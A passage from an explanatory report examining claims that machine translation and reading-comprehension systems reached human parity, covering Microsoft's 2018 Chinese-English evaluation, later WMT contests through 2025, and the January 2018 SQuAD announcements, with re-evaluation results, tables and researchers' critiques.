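| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | Yes |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | Yes |

The professionals did not contradict Microsoft's result when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, which is what Microsoft had measured. When they judged the accuracy of whole documents, they preferred the human translation.

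One of the articles was six sentences long and described a new app. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Combo-6 translated the name as "Twitter Move Car" in one place, "WeChat mobile" in another and "WeChat Move" in a third. Someone who reads the whole article may well think it is about three different apps, but a rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" finds a plausible name and has no reason to take off marks.

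Pronouns cause similar trouble. In an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, the Chinese text often leaves out pronouns that English needs. Combo-6 referred to her family and parents as "his family" and "their parents", while the human translator consistently used "she" and "her".

The fluency results are a separate problem for Microsoft's claim, because raters preferred the human version by 51% to 32% even on single sentences. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, so a translation could score highly even if its English was slightly awkward. The fluency results surprised Läubli and colleagues because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural translation. They suggested that the accuracy raters, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have tolerated English that followed the Chinese too literally.

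The study was small, and agreement between raters was low (κ between 0.13 and 0.32). Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence judgments of two of the four accuracy raters, who had seen some of the same text in whole documents, so the sentence and document results for accuracy come from partly different groups. As expected, the two remaining raters preferred the human version more often in documents (58%) than in sentences (46%), leaving out ties.

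### 181 sentences

Graham and colleagues found that Microsoft's 1,827 marks per system covered only 181 different sentences. Three raters marked each sentence in each of three rounds, giving nine marks per sentence, and the remaining marks were quality checks. Hassan and colleagues reported that nearly the same raters took part in all three rounds. Repeated marks make each sentence's score more reliable, but they do not show how the system would do on other sentences.

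Graham and colleagues calculated that such a test would need about 385 different sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between the human translation and Combo-5 on original Chinese. By the same calculation, a test with 181 sentences would detect the gap a little more than half the time, and one with the 92 sentences that were originally Chinese about a third of the time. The nine marks per sentence probably raised those chances somewhat.

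They then ran a larger test with 131 online workers, keeping Microsoft's method of direct assessment. All the articles were originally written in Chinese, and the workers saw the sentences in order. After quality checks removed about half of the scores, the results covered roughly 900 different sentences per system. The human translation averaged 80.3, a significant lead over the human-corrected Google Translate output at 76.6 and Combo-6 at 76.5.

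This is the strongest evidence against parity with the vendor's translators, because it does not depend on a few raters or a different scoring method. But it changed both the source text and the context, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

Graham and colleagues also criticized the two studies from 2018. They considered ranking less reliable than direct assessment and the groups of raters too small, and they warned that a test with about 50 documents has little statistical power. Low power is a good reason to distrust a tie, but a weaker reason to distrust the difference that Läubli and colleagues found. Small studies that do find a difference, however, often exaggerate its size.

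*Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that even a large test compares averages, referring to later contests in which machines had tied with people or beaten them. Christian Federmann had also worked on Microsoft's 2018 evaluation. As with Google's system, a good average can hide occasional serious mistakes.

### How good were the human translations?

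Hassan and colleagues had commissioned a new human translation because they distrusted the original reference, but the new one also had faults. *Attaining the Unattainable?* reports grammatical mistakes, mistranslations and omissions, including "Take a look of" for "Take a look at" and "Los Angles" for "Los Angeles". It suggests that the translator may have been inexperienced or may have carelessly corrected machine output, despite the vendor's instructions.

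Their examples all come from the half of the test set that was originally written in English. The Chinese versions of those sentences were often clumsy, which made the vendor's job harder, but they argued that a good professional would have fixed the problems anyway. If they are right, Microsoft's system matched mediocre human translations, and a better translator might have beaten it even under Microsoft's conditions.

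Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation of the original Chinese articles, this time with a check by a native English speaker. Professional raters who compared whole documents found it less accurate than the first, preferring the first vendor's version in 64% of cases and the second vendor's in 27%. The second vendor's version was also not significantly better than Combo-6 on accuracy (50% to 41% for whole documents), but raters clearly preferred it on fluency (61% to 18%).

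A bilingual member of the team then looked for errors in 150 sentences from each version, without knowing which version was which. These are the numbers of sentences with at least one error of each kind:

| Error | First vendor | Second vendor | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Mistranslated name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
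| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The second vendor got low marks for accuracy because its translations were missing words. Its editing seems to have made the English smoother by dropping details, such as the fact that a series of business meetings was recent.

The counts are useful only for comparing the columns, because they depend heavily on how strict the reader is. Hassan and colleagues applied similar categories to 500 of Combo-6's sentences and found wrong words in 7.6% of them, compared with 57% here. Still, a single strict reader found errors in more than half of the better vendor's sentences. Whether the machine matched "professional human translations" on accuracy therefore depends partly on which professional the researchers hired.

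### Microsoft's side of the argument

Microsoft was more careful with its 2018 translation claim than with its 2016 speech claim. Hassan and colleagues defined parity before claiming it, and they commissioned new human translations that were harder to match than the flawed WMT reference.

Microsoft's evaluation also followed the standard practice of the time. WMT used test sets in which half of the source text was itself a translation, and it asked raters to score single sentences. Judging whole documents takes much more work for the same number of scores, and there seemed little point in rewarding coherence when no system was designed to produce it. Läubli and colleagues wrote that their different result did not imply an error on either side, because they had asked a different question.

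Microsoft released the material needed to test its claim. According to Hassan and colleagues, the release included the two new human translations, the output of all three research systems, and every score with an anonymous identifier for the rater. Without these data, nobody could have discovered that the result depended on 181 sentences or that the machine's advantage came from text originally written in English. Läubli and colleagues praised the release, and Hany Hassan, lead author of Microsoft's paper, commented on a draft of *Attaining the Unattainable?*.

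In the announcement, Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia cautioned that the team still had to test the system on real-time news. His colleague Tie-Yan Liu said that nobody knew whether machines would ever translate any text in any language as well as a person. But the announcement did not mention that half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, and the paper did not discuss it, so even a careful reader would have taken the result as evidence about ordinary Chinese news.

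### What remains of the claim

Combo-6 was clearly a large advance. Microsoft's raters scored it 13 points above the company's own product and 15 above Google Translate, and it also beat Google Translate by a wide margin in every later comparison.

The system's tie with human translators also stands if the claim is limited to the accuracy of single sentences. Läubli and colleagues obtained a similar result with professional raters and text originally written in Chinese, but their sample was small, so the true difference could still be large.

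In the larger test by Graham and colleagues, Combo-6 also scored within 0.1 points of the version that people had made by correcting Google Translate. Graham and colleagues did not count this as human parity, because the corrected version began as machine output. But a machine that does equally well without a human editor would be valuable to customers who pay for such corrections.

The claim of parity with professional translators does not hold for Chinese news as people normally read it, in whole articles originally written in Chinese. All three re-evaluations found the vendor's human translation better under conditions closer to normal reading. The gap was modest, about four points out of 100 in the largest test, and Graham and colleagues stressed that their result concerned this one system, not machine translation in general.

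### How to test for parity

In 2020 Läubli and colleagues drew five recommendations from these experiments:

1. Choose professional translators as raters, because other people may miss subtle differences.
2. Have raters judge whole documents, so that they can notice inconsistent names and other errors that span several sentences.
3. Ask about fluency as well as accuracy, because human translators had their clearest lead there.
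4. Do not edit the human translations heavily for fluency, since this can make them less accurate.
5. Use texts originally written in the source language.

The case for original source texts is the strongest, since several studies of many languages support it and it requires little more than choosing articles carefully. WMT adopted this rule in 2019 and also began to show raters the surrounding document. The evidence for using professional raters comes from few people, and Läubli and colleagues acknowledged that hiring them to read whole documents is expensive. They also cautioned that their experiments involved four or five raters at a time, one kind of text and one language direction.

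The advice against heavy editing is more debatable. It makes sense for researchers who want to know whether a machine can match the most accurate human work. But commercial translation normally includes editing by a second person, and a company deciding whether to replace its translation agency should compare the machine's output with the edited translations the agency delivers.

*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* covers sample size, which the five recommendations leave out. Its checklist advises researchers to decide before the test how many different sentences they need for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and to report that number separately from the number of marks.

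## Machine translation in use since 2016

The nine-model system behind Microsoft's claim of March 2018 was too slow to sell, whereas Google's neural system was in use on the day it was announced. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019) describes how the company solved this problem. On 17 June 2019, Microsoft announced new default models for its translation service, covering Chinese, German, French, Hindi, Italian, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Russian, each to and from English. Microsoft said the models kept "most of the goodness" of the research system.

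### How Microsoft made its system fast enough

The main method was teacher-student training. A large, slow network (the teacher) translates a lot of text, and a small, fast network (the student) learns to produce the same translations, which is easier than learning directly from human translations. Microsoft's first students were worse than their teachers, but after many attempts the researchers trained one that reached "almost the same quality".

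They also simplified how the student model chooses words. A translation system normally compares many possible translations, whereas the student takes the most probable word at each step and never revises it. Suppose the best translation is "the blue house", and that after "the" a model gives "house" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.4. The simple method takes "house". If the best continuation has a probability of 0.3, the result has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Choosing "blue" and then "house" at 0.9 would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A teacher model translates much worse with this method, but Microsoft found that a student does only slightly worse.

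The student model also used an older, simpler type of network to generate its output. Doubling the length of a translation roughly quadruples the computation at this stage with the newer type of network, but only doubles it with the older type. Microsoft reported that this change did not reduce quality in automatic or human tests.

The engineers used two parts of the 2018 research in the new models: dual learning, which uses models that translate in opposite directions to check each other's output, and the filter that removes bad training data. They also fixed problems that matter to customers but hardly affect the average score on a news test. For example, the new models process numbers one digit at a time, which removed nearly all mistakes in translating them. The post does not mention deliberation or agreement regularization, two of the training methods that Microsoft had highlighted in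 2018.

Customers therefore received much of the technology within 15 months. It is less clear whether they received human-quality translation, because the post compares student models with teacher models but not with human translators.

### Parity claims at WMT in 2018 and 2019

The WMT contest, which had supplied the test set for Microsoft's parity claim, also produced several parity results. In 2018 one system tied with the human translation from English to Czech and another beat it. In 2019 a Facebook system beat the human translation from English to German and tied with the one from English to Russian, and several systems tied with the human translation from German to English.

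WMT had by then stopped using source texts that were themselves translations, but Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, identified three remaining problems with the 2019 results:

- Raters saw the sentences of an article in order but only one at a time, so they could not look ahead or check an earlier sentence.
- The raters were researchers and online crowd workers instead of translators. Crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgments, and only about half of those came from workers who had passed the quality checks.
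- From German to English, raters compared each translation with a human reference, not with the German. A good translation could lose marks for being worded differently. The second human translation, which competed with the machines, was much less like the reference than Facebook's translation was (a BLEU score of 21.9 against 35.9).

Toral showed translators and non-translators the competing versions of each sentence together, along with the neighboring sentences and the whole source article. The test used the first 20 articles in each direction, or a little over 300 sentences. These are the shares of judgments that favored each side, with ties making up the rest:

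| Direction and raters | Preferred Facebook's system | Preferred the human version | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, two translators | 34.9% | 36.9% | No |
| English to German, three non-translators | 42.3% | 36.7% | No |
| English to Russian, four translators | 34.4% | 42.3% | Yes |
| English to Russian, two non-translators | 35.8% | 45.5% | Yes |
| German to English, first translator | 34% | 46% | Yes, for the two translators together |
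| German to English, second translator | 35% | 57% | Yes, for the two translators together |
| German to English, one non-translator | 66% | 19% | Yes |

Toral concluded that parity held only from English to German, and that even there the system was not better than people. The German-to-English result depended on which human translation the machine's output was compared with. The table gives the figures for the second human translation. The same two translators saw no significant difference between the machine's output and the human translation that WMT had used as its reference.

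Even the surviving claim of parity means only that no difference was found between the human and machine translations. Excluding ties, the two translators preferred the human English-to-German translation in 51% of 432 comparisons, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 56%. The range is probably wider, because both translators judged the same sentences.

### Professional translators who mark errors

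A much larger experiment then changed how WMT measures quality. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark errors in texts from the 2020 contest. The translators could see the whole document and marked every error they found, up to five per segment (usually a sentence).

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a major error, which changes the meaning or breaks the grammar, adds 5 points to a translation's score. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A translation with a wrong name, an awkward phrase and a misplaced comma would therefore score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, and a perfect one would score 0.

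Six professionals worked on each language direction, and three of them marked every segment. Freitag and colleagues also collected simple scores from 0 to 6, some from crowd workers and some from a separate group of professionals. These are the average scores of the best human translation and the best machine translation under each method:

| Raters and method | English to German, human / machine | Chinese to English, human / machine |
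|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 5.31 / 5.11 | 5.09 / 5.11 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 5.16 / 3.95 | 4.34 / 4.03 |
| Professionals marking errors (lower is better) | 0.75 / 2.02 | 3.43 / 5.03 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both directions. WMT's raters had placed one of the three human translations into German last of ten entries. They scored only one human translation into English, and it came last of nine. The choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the marking of errors, since professionals also ranked the human translations above the machine translations when they gave simple scores.

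The English-to-German result also weakens the one parity claim that had survived Toral's test. The systems and articles were a year newer, so the machines should, if anything, have been better, but the best system still had more than twice the error score of the best human translation.

These results also matter for Google's 2016 announcement, because its raters used almost the same scale from 0 to 6. In 2016, human translations scored between 0.06 and 0.39 points higher than Google's system. For English to German in 2020, crowd workers put the gap between the best human and machine translations at 0.20 points, while professionals put it at 1.21. Google's raters were bilingual, but nobody knows whether they judged more like the crowd workers or the professionals. If they judged like the crowd workers, the system was much further from human quality than its scores suggested.

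### Human translations fall behind, 2022 to 2024

WMT later used error marking for some language pairs each year and ranked a human translation alongside the machine systems. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the rankings in *REBEAL*. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of the six campaigns with usable data, including English to Chinese in 2022. In the sixth, Chinese to English in 2023, it came 12th of 16.

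In 2024, no human translation ranked first in any of the three campaigns. The human translation ranked second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. The two human translations for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

One explanation is that WMT's human translations were poor. Raters found at least one error in 87% of the segments of the Chinese-to-English human translation that came 12th. But the share was 86% for the English-to-Chinese translation that had come first a year earlier, so it depends on how strict the raters are and how difficult the text is, as well as on the translator. The English-to-Spanish result is more convincing because seven machines did better than a human translation with errors in only 19% of its segments, the lowest share in any of the nine campaigns.

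*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machines beat the human reference on accuracy in a smaller set of the 2024 data, a result it calls unthinkable a few years earlier. It also found that the systems' ranking changed with the evaluation method, so small differences in rank mean little.

### The 2025 contest by language

The 2025 contest is the fullest comparison of people and large language models as translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a human translation. All the texts were originally written in the source language, and the organizers deliberately picked difficult news, speech and social media texts. The raters, mostly professional translators or trained native speakers, saw whole passages in context. For most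 pairs, they marked the errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs and matched or beat the human translation in ten of them. These are the results for most of the pairs, and scores are comparable only within a row:

| Direction | Human score | Best machine score | Place of the human translation |
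|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
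| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

A range such as 4–6 means the scores were too close to determine an exact rank. Human translators also ranked first for Japanese to Chinese and tied for first for English to Korean. The raters scored both of these language pairs with MQM.

For English to Chinese, the human translation came first in 2022, but in 2025 it scored significantly lower than several publicly available models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The exact ranking may be unreliable, because the raters' scores for this language pair had a correlation of only 0.23 on a shared set of passages and each system was scored on only about 200 passages. However, random disagreement between raters would not by itself put ten machine translation systems ahead of the human translator.

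Professionals produced the human translations, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that not all of these translations received the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets. The result therefore shows that machines beat one professional's ordinary work. Microsoft's 2018 evaluation used a similar standard, and later tests have removed most of its other weaknesses.

A closer check of the Serbian translations supports the main ranking. One researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents in nine versions, noting both errors and unusually natural phrasing. Gemini clearly beat the human translator on errors. It produced seven of the 15 error-free translations, compared with five from another machine and three from the human. Unusually natural phrasing made up about 4% of the words in the human version, 3.5% in Gemini's and almost 6% in that of a lower-ranked machine,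 the highest share. These differences are only suggestive because there was a single rater.

### Speech, stories and small languages

Speech was the hardest type of text in 2025. The best English-to-Estonian system averaged 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction, and the best English-to-Russian system averaged 77.0 and 94.8. Speech recognition errors probably account for much of the difference. The speech came from online videos, and contestants received uncorrected transcripts produced by OpenAI's Whisper, though they could also use the original audio. Raters judged the translations against the video, so a wrongly transcribed word counted against the translation.

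The high scores for fiction do not show that machines can translate novels as well as people. The English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story, and the organizers had too little fiction to select the difficult parts. Marking errors is also a poor way to judge style, because a translation with no mistakes can score almost 100 and still be dull to read.

Translation quality drops sharply for languages with little training data. From English to Maasai, a language of Kenya, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100, and many systems produced Swahili instead. The human translation scored only 9.6, which suggests a problem with that translation or the raters as well. The close scores are therefore not useful evidence of parity. In Egyptian Arabic, systems often produced the formal standard language instead of the dialect, and nine of the 18 systems that people evaluated scored below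 5.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes. Seven models translated the contest's texts, and automatic judges chose the best version of each document. A language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the judges had chosen fluent Russian over correct Kazakh.

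### Ordinary services and everyday texts

The best system in a contest is often not the one that people use. WMT also enters popular online translation services without naming them, and the quality of one of these, labelled ONLINE-B, varied widely between languages in 2025. It scored 90.6 against the human translator's 88.7 into Serbian, but 78.0 against 89.2 into Japanese, 60.2 against 83.1 into Estonian, and 51.8 against 87.5 into Icelandic. The 2016 claim that machine translation was nearly as good as a person was therefore true of this service in Serbian nine years later, but badly wrong in Icelandic.

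Microsoft's translation service now trails the leading language models. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology company Tencent on its newest translation models, gives Microsoft Translator 89.1 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 95.2 for translation between English and 31 other widely used languages. On the texts from WMT's 2026 contest, Microsoft Translator scored 66.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5. Part of the gap on the contest texts may come from the contest's instructions about tone, terminology and formatting, which a conventional translation service may not be able to follow.

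The same report includes a rare count of errors in texts from real use. Tencent analyzed 5,000 translations by its previous model in ten subject areas. It found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them and missing or added content in 21%. The new model cut the share with missing or added content by 74%, to between 5% and 6%, and the share with mistranslations by 43%. If "mistranslation" covers the same problems as "accuracy", about a third of translations would still contain at least one.

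AI models counted these errors and gave these scores, so the numbers are less reliable than WMT's human evaluations. When Tencent compared its automatic judge with ten professional annotators, the judge picked the better of two translations 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the average annotator. Both figures are low, since guessing would get about half right. At WMT in 2025, an earlier system in Tencent's Hunyuan family came first on automatic scores for nearly every language pair but fell behind Gemini when people judged the translations. Its developers had used automatic judges to train it.

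The count is still useful as a rough guide. A system can match a translator's average in a contest and still make at least one mistake in a large share of the texts that customers send. A wrong word in a restaurant review is harmless, but a missing "not" in medicine instructions could injure someone. WMT's 2025 and 2026 test sets had no medical or legal category, so good results on them do not show that unchecked machine translation is safe for a hospital or a court.

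### Translators as editors

Changes in translators' work give separate evidence about quality. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of starting from the source text. WMT's organizers once used human translations as the standard for judging machines. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged the translators who prepared its human references to post-edit machine drafts, and it planned to have no human translation at all for many language pairs.

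*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every machine, and human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The paper gives two possible explanations. A person and a machine together may do better than either alone, or the judge may score translations that stay close to the source, as machine drafts tend to, above freer ones. Choosing between these explanations would require human ratings.

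Post-editing requires only that a machine's draft be worth correcting, which is a lower standard than parity. Suppose a translator needs 60 minutes to translate a page and 40 minutes to correct a machine's version. Post-editing then saves an agency a third of the time, even if every draft contains a mistake that its customers would never accept. Machine translation can therefore change how translators work long before it equals them. Conversely, even if a machine equals a translator on average, a court may still require a person to take responsibility for the text.

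Pay and employment are even less direct measures. If a page costs less to translate, companies may have more pages translated, so the number of jobs could stay steady while the rate per page falls. Rates could also fall because of competition between translators. Neither figure can show how good an unedited translation is, though a lasting shift of paid work towards editing would be strong evidence that machine drafts are useful.

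### When human quality arrived

Google announced an improvement in 2016 and released it to users in most languages within a year, but machine translation took much longer to reach human quality. In this table, "reached" means that raters who marked errors scored at least one machine's translation as highly as a professional's translation of the same text.

| Direction or type of text | Judgment | Time after the announcements |
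|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Reached by 2023, though against a single human translation with many marked errors | About seven years after Google's and five and a half after Microsoft's |
| English to Spanish | Reached by 2024 | About eight years after Google's |
| English to Chinese | Reached by November 2025; the human translation still came first in 2022 | About nine years after Google's |
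| French to and from English, and Spanish to English | Likely, given the results for similar languages, but WMT's tests since 2022 did not compare people and machines on them | Unknown |
| English to German | Reached by 2024 | About eight years after Google's |
| English to Czech, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | Reached by November 2025 | About nine years after Google's |
| English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese | Not reached in November 2025 | More than nine years after Google's |
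| Egyptian Arabic and languages with very little data, such as Maasai | Not shown to be reached | More than ten years after Google's so far |
| Medical and legal texts without human checking | Not shown to be reached | More than ten years after Google's so far |

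## The SQuAD reading-comprehension announcements of January 2018

On 15 January 2018, two months before Microsoft's translation claim, Microsoft and Alibaba each announced that its system had beaten the human score on SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford University researchers had published in 2016. People argued about what the test required and how well humans had really done on it, but nobody disputed the systems' scores, because a short computer program can mark the answers. Judging a translation, by contrast, takes bilingual raters.

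### Why every answer is in the paragraph

Rajpurkar and colleagues built the dataset in three steps:

1. They drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, judged by the links between articles, and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs.
2. Paid online workers in the United States and Canada wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the answer to each one in the text. The website encouraged them to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph.
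3. The researchers set aside a tenth of the articles for development and another tenth for a hidden test. For these, at least two more workers answered each question by highlighting the shortest passage that would do.

Every SQuAD answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph, so a program can mark it just by comparing words. If people could answer freely, someone would have to decide whether "gravity" and "the Earth's pull" mean the same thing. Multiple-choice answers are also easy to mark, but a guesser with four options is right a quarter of the time. A paragraph of 120 words contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 possible spans, and random guesses on the SQuAD test set matched a correct answer exactly only 1.3% of the time.

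The format also let the researchers collect far more questions than earlier datasets of similar quality had. One of these, MCTest, had 2,640.

The drawback is that every question must have an answer stated in the paragraph. One of the dataset's sample questions is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity". A reader has to recognize that "under" introduces a cause here, which takes more than matching words, but can then copy the answer from the text. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions and found that only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

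Systems of this period typically estimated two probabilities for each word in the paragraph, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. They then chose the span whose start and end probabilities had the highest product. If "gravity" has a probability of 0.8 as the first word and 0.9 as the last, that one-word answer scores 0.72. If "under" has a probability of 0.15 as the first word, "under gravity" scores 0.15 × 0.9, or about 0.14.

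Much of the task was choosing exactly where the answer began and ended. Rajpurkar and colleagues' baseline, a simple statistical model, picked the right sentence 79% of the time but exactly the right span only about 40% of the time.

### One question, two scores

People also disagree about boundaries. Rajpurkar and colleagues give "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as a typical mismatch. Suppose that three workers answered that question as follows:

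- First worker: "movement of the monsoon trough"
- Second worker: "monsoon trough"
- Third worker: "movement of the monsoon trough"

The second worker's answer is the human attempt, and the other two are the references. The attempt matches neither, so exact match is 0. Not counting "the", it contains two of the reference's four words and no others, so F1 is 67%.

Now suppose a machine also answers "monsoon trough". The program compares the machine's answer with all three workers' answers, including the second worker's. The machine therefore gets 100% on both measures, although the second worker got less for the same answer.

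On every test question, the machine's answer was compared with one more reference answer than the person's was. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims that machines outperform people at language tasks, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that SQuAD's method probably underestimates human performance.

Suppose, as a made-up example of the effect, that a question has a short and a long acceptable answer and that 70% of people highlight the short one. One person's answer would then match at least one of two other people's answers 79% of the time. A machine that chose between the answers as people do, but was compared with three people instead of two, would match at least one of them 88% of the time. A machine that had learned to always give the short answer would do so 97% of the time.

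These differences have nothing to do with understanding the paragraph. If only one question in ten were like this, the extra reference alone would account for 0.9 percentage points, more than Microsoft's 0.35-point lead over the human score in January 2018.

Evidence from the dataset suggests that disagreement over where answers start and end lowered the human score. On the development questions, people's F1 was 94% for dates, which leave little room for choice, and 82% for verb phrases, which can start and end in several reasonable places. Some questions were also vague. Full Fact found that when asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker had answered "Edinburgh" and two had answered "Scottish Parliament building". In the sample of 192 questions, the researchers classed 6.1% as ambiguous, either because they disagreed with the worker's answer or because the question had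 more than one answer.

The human score also changed between versions of the dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 for humans on the version 1.0 test set. Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1 gives 82.3% and 91.2%, although a machine tested on both versions had similar results. A system on the leaderboard first scored above 77.0% exact match in July 2017, so the companies could have announced the same milestone six months earlier if Stanford had kept the original human figure.

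### The scores of January 2018

Teams do not see the test questions. They submit their programs to Stanford, which runs them and publishes the results. These are the scores behind the two announcements:

| | Submitted | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | – | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Microsoft's r-net+ | 3 January | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba's SLQA+ | 5 January | 82.440 | 88.607 |

Both systems passed the human score on exact match only. On F1 they were more than 2.6 points behind.

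The test set has 9,533 questions, according to *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020). Microsoft therefore beat the human score by about 33 questions and Alibaba by about 13. Chance can easily move a score of around 82% by 0.4 points on a test of this size, so both results are best read as ties on exact match.

The two measures disagreed because exact match scores a near miss the same as a completely wrong answer. When people's answers were not exact matches, their average F1 was 50%, compared with 35% for Alibaba's system and 34% for Microsoft's. These averages are calculated from the published scores as (F1 − EM) / (100 − EM), where EM is the exact-match score, since an exact answer has an F1 of 100%.

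When people's answers didn't exactly match a reference, they usually overlapped with one. The machines more often gave answers with no overlap. For example, when asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, Microsoft's system named Josh Norman, who had four, although the paragraph credited Kurt Coleman with seven. F1 is the more informative measure here because it distinguishes this kind of mistake from a disagreement over whether to include "movement of".

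Both entries were ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. Microsoft's best single model scored 79.9% on exact match and Alibaba's 80.4%, both below the human score. Single models passed the human score by May 2018.

The result was also a smaller advance than the word "milestone" suggests. An ensemble that Microsoft submitted on 17 December 2017 had scored 82.1%, about 16 questions short of the human score, and a team from the Chinese company Tencent reached 81.8% five days later.

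The companies did not agree on who had been first. Microsoft's entry has the earlier date on the leaderboard, but The Daily Star's *Alibaba's AI outguns humans in reading test* reported that Microsoft's result became final a day after Alibaba's. Alizila dated Alibaba's score to 11 January. Alibaba told the press that no machine had outperformed humans on such a test before. eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* reported that the two shared first place because Microsoft led on exact match and Alibaba on F1. Their exact-match scores were only about 20 questions apart, so the order hardly matters.

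### What the companies said

Microsoft announced that its team had reached "the human parity milestone" on SQuAD. Its post and Alizila's both gave correctly labelled exact-match scores, but neither mentioned F1, the leaderboard's other measure, on which humans still scored higher.

Microsoft was otherwise the more careful of the two. Ming Zhou, a research manager who also spoke for the company's translation project, said that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. The post also described two problems the team was still working on. One was answering follow-up questions, such as "What city was she born in?" after a question about when a prime minister was born. The other was combining facts from several sentences, such as working out that someone born in Hawaii is a US citizen.

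Alibaba's article contained no such warning. Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, also said that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. They could do so if someone first gave them a paragraph containing the answer, a condition the article left out. Valley News quotes him as saying that the technology would reduce the need for human input "in an unprecedented way".

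### How researchers replied

SQuAD's creators did not endorse the broader claims. Pranav Rajpurkar told Valley News that there was "actually quite a big jump" to make before machines could truly read. His colleague Percy Liang said that even elementary school reading tests were harder, because they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise.

Other researchers made more specific objections:

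- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web that SQuAD showed machines could highlight relevant passages, "not that they understand those passages".
- Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the systems were brittle and that small changes to a paragraph led to very bad results.
- Stephen Merity, a researcher at the software company Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said it was "madness" to call it superhuman, because a model had no way to signal that a paragraph did not contain the answer.
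- Ernest Davis of New York University pointed out that readers draw on what they already know about the world, which the test hardly required.

Etzioni's and Merity's objections were testable, and researchers tested both.

Yoav Goldberg's argument that the human score was a check on the data and showed little about people's abilities is only partly fair to the companies. Rajpurkar and colleagues did collect the extra answers partly to make the scoring more reliable. But they also presented the result as "human performance" and used the gap between it and their own model's score as evidence that the test was a worthwhile challenge. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017), a post about a student competition, described "rivaling human-level performance" as a challenge that was still open. Microsoft and Alibaba took up a comparison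 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had offered, and extended it from SQuAD to reading in general.

### Adding a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang had published evidence that SQuAD systems were brittle before the companies made their announcements. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

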